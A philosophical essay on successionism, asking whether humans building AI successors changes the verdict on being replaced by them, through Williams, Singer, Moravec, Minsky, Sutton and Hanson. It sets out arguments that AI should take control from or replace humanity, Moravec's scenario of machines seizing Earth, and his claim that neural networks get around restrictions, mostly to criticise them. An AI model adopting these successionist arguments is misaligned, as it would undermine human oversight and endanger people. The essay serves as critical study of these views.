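# Whether creating our successors changes the verdict on being replaced by them

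## What does the alien case show, and what changes if we build the successors?

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should replace humanity or take control from it, or at least that people should not resist if it does. Such ideas have gained momentum in recent years, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humanity could cease to direct its own affairs. They raise an older philosophical question. If wiser and kinder beings appeared, and the world would go better with them and without us, would we have any good reason to object? The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought we would, and argued for this in his essay *The Human Prejudice* by imagining aliens from another planet. Successionists have in mind beings that humans would build, and it is an open question whether that difference alone changes the verdict.

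"Replacement" here means that humans cease to exist and other beings take their place. It does not include cases where humans survive but are no longer in charge. "Successors" are the beings that would take humanity's place, whatever their origin. "Authorship" means that humans created and shaped the successors.

### The charge of prejudice

Human beings give one another special consideration simply because they are human. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Critics call this speciesism and class it with racism and sexism. They regard "She's one of us" as a bias rather than a reason. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher Williams mainly has in mind, would instead consider whether each individual creature has properties such as self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense. Such critics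 think we should judge outcomes impartially, by reasons that any rational being could share, and give no extra weight to our own group.

Williams replies that there is no cosmic point of view, so humans have no rank in the universe. People who favour humans therefore need not claim that humans matter absolutely, only that they matter *to us*. He then argues that critics who say it is simply better for the world to contain rational beings than humans as such seem to assume a cosmic ranking themselves. Williams is not discussing AI, but his argument also counts against the tempting thought that greater intelligence by itself gives our successors a better claim to the future, since their intelligence would have no more cosmic importance than ours.

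In his teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, Ned Hettinger casts doubt on how much this argument establishes by asking why a critic of human privilege would need a cosmic point of view. Someone can hold, from a human point of view, that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. That seems right. Without a cosmic ranking, neither the critic nor the defender of human privilege can claim that only the other's values lack foundations.

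Williams also argues against the impartial standard by attacking a device that utilitarians use to explain it, an ideal observer who knows everything and cares equally about all suffering. He asks readers to imagine being this observer. Taking on everything that every creature is suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, he argues, and anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both object that the observer should register happiness as well, and Singer adds that only an extreme pessimist would expect the suffering to outweigh the happiness. The philosopher Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sides with Williams, arguing that no sane agent who really felt all that pain would find the added pleasures much consolation. Grau may be right, but what a mind could bear is a different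 question from what would be best, so Singer's objection seems to survive.

### The visitors arrive

Williams brings in aliens because other animals cannot argue with us or ask for a justification. So the only moral question about animals is how we ought to treat them. If aliens arrived who could communicate with us, had advanced technology and lived by rules they understood, asking only how we should treat them would leave out most of the problem.

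Some versions are still easy. If the visitors propose to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. Williams borrows a remark from the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner that a man who strikes down a tiger attacking him is defending himself and has no need to defend his right. Visitors who only want to help, in ways we can recognise as help, don't pose much difficulty either.

He then makes the case harder. Suppose the visitors are benevolent but also unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and they would like to live closely with us. A philosopher may point out that benevolence is a moral quality and appearance is not. But suppose the visitors also aim, without any aggression, to make the whole world what we would call more disgusting. Good will on both sides would not settle how we could live together.

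Next he removes the disgust by making the visitors tolerable to look at. They are extremely benevolent and reasonable, and far more successful than we are at running peaceable societies. Experience has taught them that such societies need to be managed, and that too much species self-assertion, or even too much cultural autonomy, destroys them. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices, and of as many of our cultural peculiarities as stability requires. He asks whether opponents of speciesism would want humans to join these managers on principle, rather than because humans could not win.

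Humans would split over it. Williams calls those who side with the managers collaborators and the rest resisters, and he expects to find the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters organise under banners such as "Defend humanity". He compares them with Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical concept even though "Basque" is not, so someone who thinks the separatists wrong can still see that they are making an ethical appeal. Species loyalty is the same sort of concept. It means siding with human beings because they are human and so are we. Williams's main lesson is that this is "an ethical concept we already have", not one the aliens would force us to invent. We act on it when we rush to a fire because there are people inside. We have not needed to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can hold the same concept about its own species.

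The collaborators need arguments that their fellow humans can follow, but if they are collaborating on principle, the aliens must be able to accept those arguments too. Such shared principles might not favour collaboration, since the two species might be too different to live together and do best with a non-aggression pact and some distance. If they are to live together, though, the shared principles may not justify human prejudices or even allow them. If the aliens know from long experience that tolerating such prejudices leads to injustice, then the collaborators must be right to give them up.

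Williams then considers a stronger conclusion. The aliens, fair-minded and far-sighted, may come to think that our prejudices are beyond reform and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He claims only that wise aliens might think this and that an impartial moralist might agree, not that either would have to. But a moralist who hesitated to agree could not be sure that the reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. The only question left, Williams writes, seems to be "Which side are you on?"

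### What the question proves

The alien case supports only limited conclusions. It shows that a person can resist replacement without being confused. "Because we are human" is an intelligible ethical reason to resist, and it doesn't require believing that humans rank high in the scheme of things. The case also shows that people who adopt the impartial standard without reservation have no guarantee that it will leave a place for them.

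The alien case does not show that the resisters are right. Williams himself says that people may dispute the worth of any loyalty to a group, and he mentions that such loyalties often come with lies about differences and sheer violence. He also doesn't say how much species loyalty should weigh against, for instance, an enormous gain in welfare for others. In his notes, Hettinger asks why partiality toward our own species should need no justification when some partialities are praiseworthy and others are not, and how a story about disgusting visitors is supposed to show that it needs none. Williams comes closest to an answer when he observes that racists and sexists, once they had to justify themselves, produced further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. But he concedes that this does not show that it isn't a prejudice,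 and a critic can always say that it shows how deep the prejudice is.

Savulescu and Singer think loyalty to our species is arbitrary. Singer calls it tribal. Savulescu argues that being human is merely having a certain chromosomal structure or a capacity to interbreed, and that neither has any moral significance, while consciousness and rationality do. He imagines us discovering that half of the human population is silicon-based, and takes the fact that we probably wouldn't care as proof that species does not matter to us. Grau agrees that we would not be much bothered, but argues that the "human being" of moral thought is a folk concept, the everyday idea of a kind we belong to, with evaluation built into it. This concept is older than genetics and does not depend on it. The silicon-based neighbours would still fall under it, so the example discredits only the biological concept. This is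 a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes species loyalty harder to use against machines, because a concept that includes silicon-based neighbours does not exclude beings simply for being made of silicon.

Singer more bluntly accepts the conclusion of the alien case. He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded, well-informed judge could decide that our species had to be removed. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks the courageous course would be to overcome our instinct and be "on the side that does what is right". The case has no force against readers who agree with him, because it relies on their finding the conclusion intolerable. Savulescu allows that morality might favour the superior beings, but adds that self-interest can still give people reason to fight. Grau fairly objects that this changes the subject, because Williams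 wanted to know whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance *as a moralist*. Grau traces the dispute to two sensibilities, one that treats moral theory as authoritative and one that does not, and he doubts that argument will ever reconcile them.

Savulescu later co-wrote a milder paper, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016), which varies who is inside the burning building. If the people trapped there are permanently unconscious, the idea that we must send everything we have is much less compelling. If one room holds an unconscious human and another holds a benevolent extra-terrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they think we ought to save the extra-terrestrial. But if both are persons and only one is human, it seems permissible to choose the human. They suggest this could be because only humans share the biological and cultural history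 in which our distinctive capacities developed.

The resulting partiality is weak. It applies only once we have met our duties to all persons, human or not, and the three philosophers are unsure that it would survive scrutiny. It could break a tie over whom to save from a fire, but it will not decide whether humanity should give way to something much better. Still, their account bases loyalty on where we have come from rather than on what we are, and origin is what separates an alien from a machine that people built.

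The same chapter gives a reason to resist replacement that does not depend on taking sides. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could take their place. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with a finer Great Pyramid that we could build only on the site of the old one, which we would have to destroy. Cohen's view gives us a reason to leave the old one alone. He accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss, though we should still lament what had gone. He said that we have reason to preserve human beings because they exhibit a certain form of value, and an additional reason because they are us. The appeal to existing value would apply whether aliens or machines replaced us, because it concerns the value of what is lost.

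### Control and replacement

Williams's story contains two fates that are easy to confuse. Under the managers, humans go on living but no longer run things, whereas under the final proposal no humans remain. Either can happen without the other. Humans might be well cared for and last a million years without making a single important decision, or they might be in full control of their affairs and choose to have no more children and leave the planet to machines.

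In 2026 the debate over successionism gained two terms. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. In its mild form, it holds that AI systems nobody can corrupt might make possible better kinds of government than human bureaucracies. In its strong form, it holds that humans should not make choices at all, even about their own lives. Experiential successionism concerns whose experience gives the world its moral worth. It holds that a universe with only AI systems, and no humans or other organic life, could be good, and better than a human future.

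Real positions do not always fall neatly on one side. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats succession as a way humanity might give up setting its own goals, which is a matter of control. It also mentions successionists who explicitly oppose the torment or destruction of humans but remain open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it. Its more extreme example is Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI-based godhead. Worshipping an AI involves handing over authority to it, but does not require the worshipper to disappear.

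To get from an argument for giving up control to an argument for replacement, Williams needs the extra premise that our faults can't be reformed. If managers could keep us in good order, they would have no reason to remove us. The line between management and removal is also unclear, because managers who removed enough of our traits might leave creatures who were human only by descent.

Replacement could also happen in different ways, such as by killing or because people stopped having children. Killing billions of persons would be terrible by Singer's criteria too, since they give special weight to persons of any species. Species loyalty makes a distinctive difference to the verdict in the gentler case, where everyone now alive lives out a full life and no humans come after them.

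### The same beings, built here

In a variant of Williams's alien case, the only difference is that humans made the beings who judge us. These beings are exactly as wise and benevolent as the aliens, and the world goes exactly as well under them.

The alien case already appears in writing about AI. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), a draft for a conference on artificial general intelligence, opens with spaceships due to reach Earth in 2040. The aliens have intercepted our broadcasts and scanned everything on our internet. Would we try to become better people before they landed? Would we hope that they came from a compassionate civilisation rather than a line of warlike and manipulative ones? We could do little except hope about the aliens' origins, but we would have much more influence over the origins of successors we built ourselves.

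Creating our successors involves several facts, which may not all support the same verdict. The most obvious is that people cause these successors to exist, whereas nobody on Earth causes the aliens to come, unless our stray broadcasts attracted them.

People who build their successors could also have chosen not to. Williams's humans can act only after the aliens have landed, when they are dealing with beings who already exist and have plans of their own. Deciding not to build frustrates no existing successor and drives nobody off the planet, so resisting at that stage does far less harm than it ever could in the alien case. Once the successors exist and have interests, that option is gone, and refusing them a place begins to look much more like refusing the aliens.

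Makers also have some influence over what their creations care about, perhaps including the standard by which those creations find humanity wanting. Aliens get their values elsewhere, and their opinion is interesting partly because it is independent. Williams wanted a point of view on human activities, other than our own, that we could respect. If the successors are as wise as the aliens, their verdict is no less likely to be correct, but it is not an outside opinion, and their makers would have reason to wonder how much of it they had put there. This influence comes in degrees, and successors designed by earlier machines would reflect less of any human's intentions.

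Inheritance, unlike shaping, doesn't require anyone to intend it. The aliens of 2040 have read what we put on the internet, but a system that learned from the same material is partly formed by it, including our bad habits. This complicates Pugh and colleagues' account of partiality. If a shared cultural past partly grounds our preference for one another, it is no longer obvious that only humans share that past.

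Finally, "we" is too broad a term for those who build the successors. Aliens would come from outside for everyone, but only some people build AI systems, and the rest may neither have helped nor agreed. For those people, the successors would come from outside almost as much as aliens would. Williams's scenario includes collaborators and resisters, all responding to an arrival that none of them caused. It includes no one who invited the aliens, who would correspond to the builders.

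Creating our successors could change the verdict in two ways. First, it could weaken the case for resisting them. "Defend humanity" sets us against them, but that division is less clear if the successors are in some sense our offspring, as the roboticist Hans Moravec implied when he called such machines "mind children". Second, it could make the builders responsible for the end of humanity, whereas no human would be responsible for an alien landing. The builders would have caused the situation and could have avoided it, so they would have more to answer for, both to the successors and to other people. Both answers could be true, because the successors' standing with us is a separate question from the builders' conduct.

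Creating the successors ourselves may also make no difference to the verdict, and people who would hand over the planet can agree on this with people who would fight for it. A strict impartialist considers only how well the world goes, so the successors' origin is irrelevant. Savulescu, in a passage that Grau quotes, writes of reasons to "save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line, apparently treating saving and creating alike. A strict resister can reply that the successors are not human, whoever built them.

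## What did Moravec, Minsky and Sutton argue?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that creating our successors almost completely changes the verdict on being replaced by them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence in about forty years and then far surpass it. He did not expect humanity to survive this in its present form, and he was cheerful about it. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which he described future machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants".

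### Culture takes over from genes

Moravec's argument begins with a general account of inheritance, which he summarizes in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the book. Our DNA holds about a billion bits of information, accumulated over at least three billion years as natural selection eliminated many failures and preserved a few successes. Selection eventually produced nervous systems that could learn. Moravec treats learning as a faster kind of evolution, because an animal that learns can change its behavior without needing a new body. Once animals could pass on what they had learned, by example and later through language, they had a second form of inheritance alongside their genes. Information technology has sped up this second inheritance so much that engineers now rediscover in years what biological evolution took millions of years to find.

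So far culture has needed human bodies to carry it. But in *Mind Children* Moravec argues that machines do more of the work of maintaining culture every year, and will eventually handle their own upkeep, reproduction and improvement. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. He calls this a genetic takeover and says it will leave our DNA without a role.

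To conclude from this forecast that we shouldn't mind being replaced, Moravec also needs a view about which inheritance matters to us, and he hints at one in a passage about death. Our genes usually outlive us, reshuffled in our children and relatives, but much of what a person has worked to learn dies with them. He calls this devastating for our mental half. On this view, machines could inherit the part of us that is lost in biological reproduction. This understates what ordinary children inherit, since they also get a language, skills and often a religion from the people who raise them, but it explains why Moravec did not think of the machines as second-best heirs.

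Moravec drew the comparison with generations most plainly in *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview with the science fiction writer Charles Platt for *Wired*. The robots "will be a continuation of us", he said, and will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. Those adults do all die, though, and if they can accept this, it is because things they cared about go on after them. The comparison therefore depends on what gets passed on. When one human generation follows another, the species goes on, along with families, languages and many of the parents' concerns. In Moravec's future the species ends, so the machines' cultural inheritance has to make up for its loss.

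Moravec also ran together two different futures. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), a talk on the coming generations of robots, he said that humanity will either have produced "a worthy successor" or have transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view. But the difference is not just a matter of viewpoint, because it affects who survives. If a person could move their mind into a machine, as Moravec believed, someone who used to be human might survive, whereas if a company builds a robot and its customers die of old age, none of those customers has survived.

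People still confuse uploading themselves with creating successors. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, because people could upload their consciousnesses instead. Uploading would at best keep an existing person going, whereas having a child creates a new one. Machines could replace us without ever having been human, so Moravec's argument has to hold for machines that aren't uploads of anyone.

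### Do the machines inherit our values?

Culture includes know-how, such as recipes, theorems and ways of making steel, as well as ideas about what is worth doing. Moravec's evidence that culture has overtaken genes is nearly all about know-how. Machines could take over all our engineering without caring about anything we care about. An occupying army may take over a country's railways, maps and factories, but nobody there regards the soldiers as the country's next generation. To regard the machines as our next generation, Moravec therefore needs the premise that they will share at least some of our goals and values.

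In the *Wired* interview he does say that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours", but he is talking about robots that are still "in our thrall", which people design and program to serve them. Platt, in his own commentary in the article, makes the much stronger claim that the superintelligent machines of the far future should keep many of our priorities and values, because they will develop from our initial programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA. Moravec himself says at that point that the machines will be interested in us because we are their past, just as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth. This is not very reassuring, because biologists can be fascinated by the earliest microbes without doing anything for the sake of microbes.

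In the 1994 talk, Moravec explained how people would give the early machines their goals. He expected robots to advance through four generations of about a decade each. The first would follow fixed programs, the second would learn from experience, the third would simulate actions before taking them, and the fourth would reason. Simple "conditioning modules" would determine what a robot liked by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. People would similarly control fully automated companies by building in the equivalent of corporate law, including human rights and rules against monopoly. They would adjust these laws when a company found a creative way to interpret them, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that went rogue.

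Under this arrangement, only humans can vote. Taxes on the robot industries pay everyone a pension, which Moravec calls the retirement "of the original-model human race". He has few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since people could build a robot to enjoy the role. These robots would share our goals roughly as a devoted servant shares an employer's. That might keep humans safe, but it is hard to see the robots as continuing humanity while humans are still around to give them orders.

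Moravec expects the servants to become independent. Companies move dangerous research into space, and when a parent company fails, its research division carries on alone. People who want to become machines also have to leave Earth and give up their legal standing as humans. Moravec calls both groups Exes. The built-in laws rarely apply in space, and they matter less as the Exes redesign themselves without human voters to direct them. Each Ex has a "constitution" of basic principles, which it seldom alters. Exes with more effective constitutions become more common and others die out, so the constitutions evolve. "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter," Moravec writes. In 1989 he had promised that machines would let our culture break free of its Darwinian roots, but by 1994 he expected selection to determine which of our values would last.

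Moravec gives a reason to hope that decency would survive. Even very intelligent beings can't foresee much about a world full of other intelligent beings, so they would have to rely partly on time-tested habits. They could also remember billions of individuals, so cheats would struggle to find anyone willing to deal with them. This may well be right about beings who are roughly equals, but it gives an Ex no reason to be decent to creatures that have nothing to trade and whose bad opinion couldn't hurt it. Moravec seems to see this. He writes that an Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten, with its materials and useful thoughts put to another's purposes, and that this may routinely happen to humans who stay too long on Earth before joining the Exes.

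The political scientist Charles Rubin (2003), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, gave a different argument against the premise. Animals can keep old features because biological evolution builds new parts on top of old ones. Machines that redesign themselves would choose what to keep, and Moravec's complaints about human life give them little reason to keep the qualities we like best. Rubin also asked who "we" are when Moravec writes about our future, and why "prey" isn't a likelier label than "parent" for a species that has lost an evolutionary competition.

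Rubin goes too far when he dismisses the hope of love or curiosity in machines because these are human characteristics. Machines might pick up human characteristics from us, and curiosity would be useful to any intelligent being. But he raises a real difficulty for anyone who follows Moravec in arguing both that there is something to gain from successors unlike us and that we can take comfort in them as our continuation. The worse human nature is, the more the first argument depends on successors who differ from us, which makes it harder to find comfort in them as our continuation.

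Moravec has since lost confidence in the controls. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports his comments from a *New York* magazine profile published in July 2026. He had expected people to design advanced AI by hand, one module for each ability. Large language models instead develop their own structure from data, and people can only adjust their responses afterwards. Moravec now thinks we will have to make way for such systems. Because neural networks get around restrictions, he doubts that restricting them will work very well. He expects them to evolve in their own direction, alongside one another and whatever else is around.

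This undermines the 1994 plan at its first stage, when people were supposed to be able to choose the machines' goals. Moravec's defenders could point out that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and so absorb our culture far more directly than his hand-built robots would have. But a system can learn what people value without valuing it, just as a scholar can know a religion thoroughly without believing it.

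### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Moravec's ideas were monstrous. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Infobae reports that in a debate with Moravec, Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity, and Moravec replied that no species lasts for ever.

This is a bad reply, because Weizenbaum was objecting to people who would help to end humanity. Even if humanity cannot go on indefinitely, that does not excuse them, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse murder.

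Whether Weizenbaum's word "genocide" is right depends on which of Moravec's endings it describes. In *Mind Children*, humans live off the machines' work for a while and then quietly fade away, like elderly parents whose children have gone off to seek their fortunes. If nobody kills anyone and people simply stop having children, "genocide" is the wrong word, though there may still be a great loss. The ending in the *Wired* interview is much more violent. Machines that have evolved in space outgrow their cousins on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. Moravec doubts that humanity would last long after that, and expects the takeover to be "swift and painless". Everyone alive at the time would presumably be a victim, so "genocide" fits this ending well enough, and the absence of pain does little to excuse the takeover.

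Moravec also offers the consolation that the machines could reconstruct our whole civilisation in a simulation by tracing atomic events backwards in time. He thinks robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. Even if such a reconstruction is possible, the machines would have to want to do it and to want to give us lives worth having, so the consolation relies on the same doubtful premise about their values.

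### Minsky and the work of evolution

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, published *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in *Scientific American* in October 1994. His answer was yes, but they "will be our children". Much of the article is about people replacing worn-out parts of their bodies, and eventually of their brains, until little biology is left. Minsky's robots therefore include what some of us might gradually become, and it is much easier to argue that those would be our continuation than that machines built from scratch would be.

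Minsky also gave a reason for caring about the inheritance. He wrote that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of all the creatures that took part in evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not end in meaningless waste. This is something like a debt to the past, whereas Moravec had mostly written about what we could look forward to.

But humans could honour that debt by surviving. If our descendants lived for another million years and went on learning, evolution's work would hardly have gone to waste. Minsky's point supports making machine heirs in case we die out for other reasons, or to go further than human brains can, but it doesn't give us a reason to let them replace us.

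On this argument, it also doesn't matter who made the heirs, because anyone who takes up what we have done prevents the waste. If Williams's aliens adopted our science, music and moral ideas, they would prevent it too, although nobody on Earth made them. Much the same is true of Moravec's argument about culture. Both men are concerned with inheritance, and building the heirs ourselves is just the most likely way to ensure that they inherit anything from us.

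### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he argued that we should prepare for succession and not resist it, while allowing that AI systems could displace us from existence. He set out his reasons for thinking succession inevitable in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. The argument has four steps:

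1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified and dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is more or less inevitable.

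Sutton's argument does not depend on who created our successors, so it does not support the view that we should welcome them because we made them. He includes human researchers because he expects them to produce superintelligence, but his conclusion would follow just as well if superintelligent aliens arrived instead. A divided humanity would find it hard to organise against the aliens, who would gain resources and power because they were more intelligent.

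The four steps also don't imply that humans cease to exist. Humans have dominated the Earth for a long time, and crows have thrived while the dodo has gone extinct. Replacement follows only if we add that the successors will want the things we need to live and won't care enough about us to leave us any. It is even less of a consequence if the successors are augmented humans, a possibility Sutton mentions, because they might be our descendants in the ordinary sense. So the steps imply a loss of control, at least for ordinary humans. They don't imply that the loss would be good, and Sutton tells Patel that the possible outcomes range from good to bad.

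Patel agreed with all four steps, but "inevitable" seems too strong. Countries have sometimes restrained a harmful technology without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Lack of unity makes restraint difficult but not impossible. The link between intelligence and power is also loose among humans, since the most intelligent people are seldom in charge. Sutton could fairly reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a human would be far larger than the gap between any two people, and that even a small advantage matters given enough time. But more time also gives people more chances to choose a different course.

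In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton suggests that we see AI as a major and inevitable stage in cosmic history, and concludes that we should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This does not follow, even if succession is inevitable. A fatal illness can be inevitable and may call for courage, but nobody takes pride in it. Whether inevitability would excuse the builders is a separate question. Sutton also recommends decentralised cooperation with AI over centralised control based on fear, as he does for relations among people. This is advice for humans and machines who share a world, so it fits poorly with the idea that one of them should disappear.

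### Pride in moving from replication to design

Sutton's case for pride doesn't depend on the four steps. Part of it is about human achievement. He says people have been trying for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities.

Sutton then asks us to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. He sees four great stages, in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people are all replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents make new intelligent beings this way when they have children. Sutton thinks we will understand the minds we design, a claim that is open to doubt, and so be able to change them in new ways and at different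 speeds. Those minds will go on to design others, and replication may disappear altogether.

The point about human achievement is partly persuasive. Anyone who helped to explain intelligence would have good reason to be proud. But they would have just as much reason if the resulting machines stayed under human control, or if people used the knowledge only to treat brain injuries. They could therefore be proud of their work without thinking that the machines should replace people.

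The cosmic part of Sutton's argument has more problems. He doesn't explain why there should be a cosmic point of view, and Williams denied that there is one. Even if there is, a transition can be enormous without being good. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs also brought about a major transition. Pride is also an odd feeling to have from the point of view of the universe, because people are proud of what is theirs, such as their work, their children or their town. Sutton leaves the human point of view to see how important the transition is, but he has to return to it to be proud, and from that point of view other people can reasonably ask what the transition will do to them.

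Pride, however, does depend on having made the successors. Nobody on Earth could be proud of the aliens for landing here, so in this respect making our successors changes how we might respond to them. But if the machines turned out to be cruel, their makers would have reason to be ashamed, which nobody would have if cruel aliens arrived. We would need to know what the successors were like before we could tell whether pride or shame was appropriate.

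### Kinship as a choice

Sutton then asked whether we should count these designed beings as part of humanity. "It's our choice," he told Patel. We can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or we can say that they are not us and be horrified. He found this puzzling, because people feel so strongly about the answer that it hardly seems like a choice.

Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle much. The Nazis were human, and we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that how we feel about change depends on how satisfied we are with the present. He thinks the present situation is pretty bad and humanity's record far from perfect. Patel responded that even someone sick of the tsar before the Russian Revolution would have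 wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first. Patel seems to have the stronger argument. Dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to look for something better, but neither the four steps nor kinship shows whether our successors would be better.

The two came closer to agreeing when they talked about raising children. Patel suggested that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but can try to teach them honesty and a refusal to do harm, and that we might treat AI the same way. Sutton wondered whether there are any values everyone could agree on. He then said it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if nobody can stop the succession, it will be imposed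 on people who don't want it.

People can become family by choice, through marriage or adoption, and these ties are as real as any others. A researcher who thinks of an AI system as offspring might therefore have some reason to spend time and money on it and to enjoy its successes. But adopting a child doesn't oblige the neighbours to leave it their houses. Likewise, if kinship with machines is a matter of choice, the people who choose it cannot make the machines kin to everyone else.

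It is also unclear why anyone should choose to regard the machines as our offspring. The machines may be kind, or have taken on much of what we value, but those would be good reasons to welcome them whatever we called them. If there are no such reasons, people who prefer to be horrified are making no mistake. And if choosing is enough to make the machines family, people could choose the aliens as well. Williams's collaborators could declare the wise visitors family, even though nobody on Earth had built them.

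On a more generous reading, Sutton has in mind a gradual change in whom people count as "us". Grau's point about silicon-based neighbours suggests that our everyday idea of a human being could stretch a long way, perhaps one day to include machines that have grown up among us. Loyalty to "us" would then extend to those machines, but it would still extend to human beings, who do not leave the group when others join it. Kinship of this kind would be a reason to make room for the machines and look after both, but not to let humans disappear.

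All this assumes that Sutton is right to call kinship a choice. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he claims that AI systems are literally our descendants.

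## Does descent from us make AI systems part of "us"?

If AI systems are our descendants, loyalty to humanity might count in their favour. Williams's resisters fight for their own kind, and a group outlasts its present members through those who come after them. So if machines belong to our next generation, someone who suppresses them in the name of humanity is attacking her own side. This argument doesn't apply to Williams's aliens, who aren't descended from us.

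An appeal to the successors' intelligence or happiness can persuade only people who already accept the impartial standard. The argument from descent might persuade people who reject that standard, because they can keep favoring their own group and need only accept that the machines belong to it.

### Hanson's evolutionary premise

Hanson, an economist who previously worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues in the 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that the human-level machines of the future are "literally our descendants", rather than rival aliens who happen to live alongside us. He thinks recent advances have made such machines seem real, and he disagrees with people who now seriously compare them to an invasion by hostile aliens.

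Hanson argues that evolution, of both DNA and culture, left us with a deep fear of strange and powerful others who live alongside us and might compete with us. This fear is useful against rivals, but he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" when it is directed at descendants, because natural selection does not favour creatures who put their own generation ahead of later ones. It generally favours instincts to side with one's descendants, including those who differ greatly from oneself.

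To apply this to machines, Hanson uses the word "genes" broadly, for whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA, but for at least ten thousand years, he says, most human "genes" have been in culture. We want AI systems to share our world, so we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, markets, law and liberty. When they help to build better systems, they will tend to pass on these same features, which are our genes in Hanson's sense.

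Some readers objected that calling machines our descendants is only a metaphor, since machines have no DNA and don't belong to our species. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he means "descendants" literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. In that theory, selection can act on anything that tends to produce later things that are similar to it and share that tendency. Those later things are its descendants, and descent through DNA is a special case.

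Hanson also compares machine minds to space settlers. Someone might want to keep everybody on Earth because space is so big that settlers would eventually dominate and might even kill those who stayed behind. Hanson thinks this person is taking sides too early. Once there are Earth people and space people, each group might sensibly back its own. Until then, the settlers are just some of our possible descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to prefer the ones who stay. Machine minds, likewise, are descendants who will spread out into the space of possible minds.

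The settlers, however, would have human parents and could come from any family on Earth. Hanson allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. With machines, that exception applies to nearly everyone who has children, because a child who could move to Mars still couldn't move into the space of possible minds unless uploading works.

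### Which lineage?

Tim Tyler, who blogs about cultural evolution, thinks Hanson has confused different kinds of inheritance. In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), Tyler distinguishes genes in the ordinary sense from memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. Machines will probably inherit our memes, but they won't inherit our DNA unless we go to considerable trouble to preserve the information in it. Tyler therefore asks, "Descendants on which lineage?" A human being carries many lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, and one can flourish while another dies out. Someone who objects to the end of the human germ line is therefore siding with her own lineage against a competing one, which is not an evolutionary mistake.

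Tyler adds that Hanson's definition would count the bacteria we excrete from our guts as our descendants. Hanson could probably accept this, since a technical term can cover odd cases, and people don't object when linguists say that French descends from Latin. But the wider he makes the term, the less he can assume about how we should treat whatever it covers. Parents look after their babies because selection on DNA favoured parents who did. It doesn't follow that selection gave us, or should have given us, the same attitude to everything that carries on some part of our culture.

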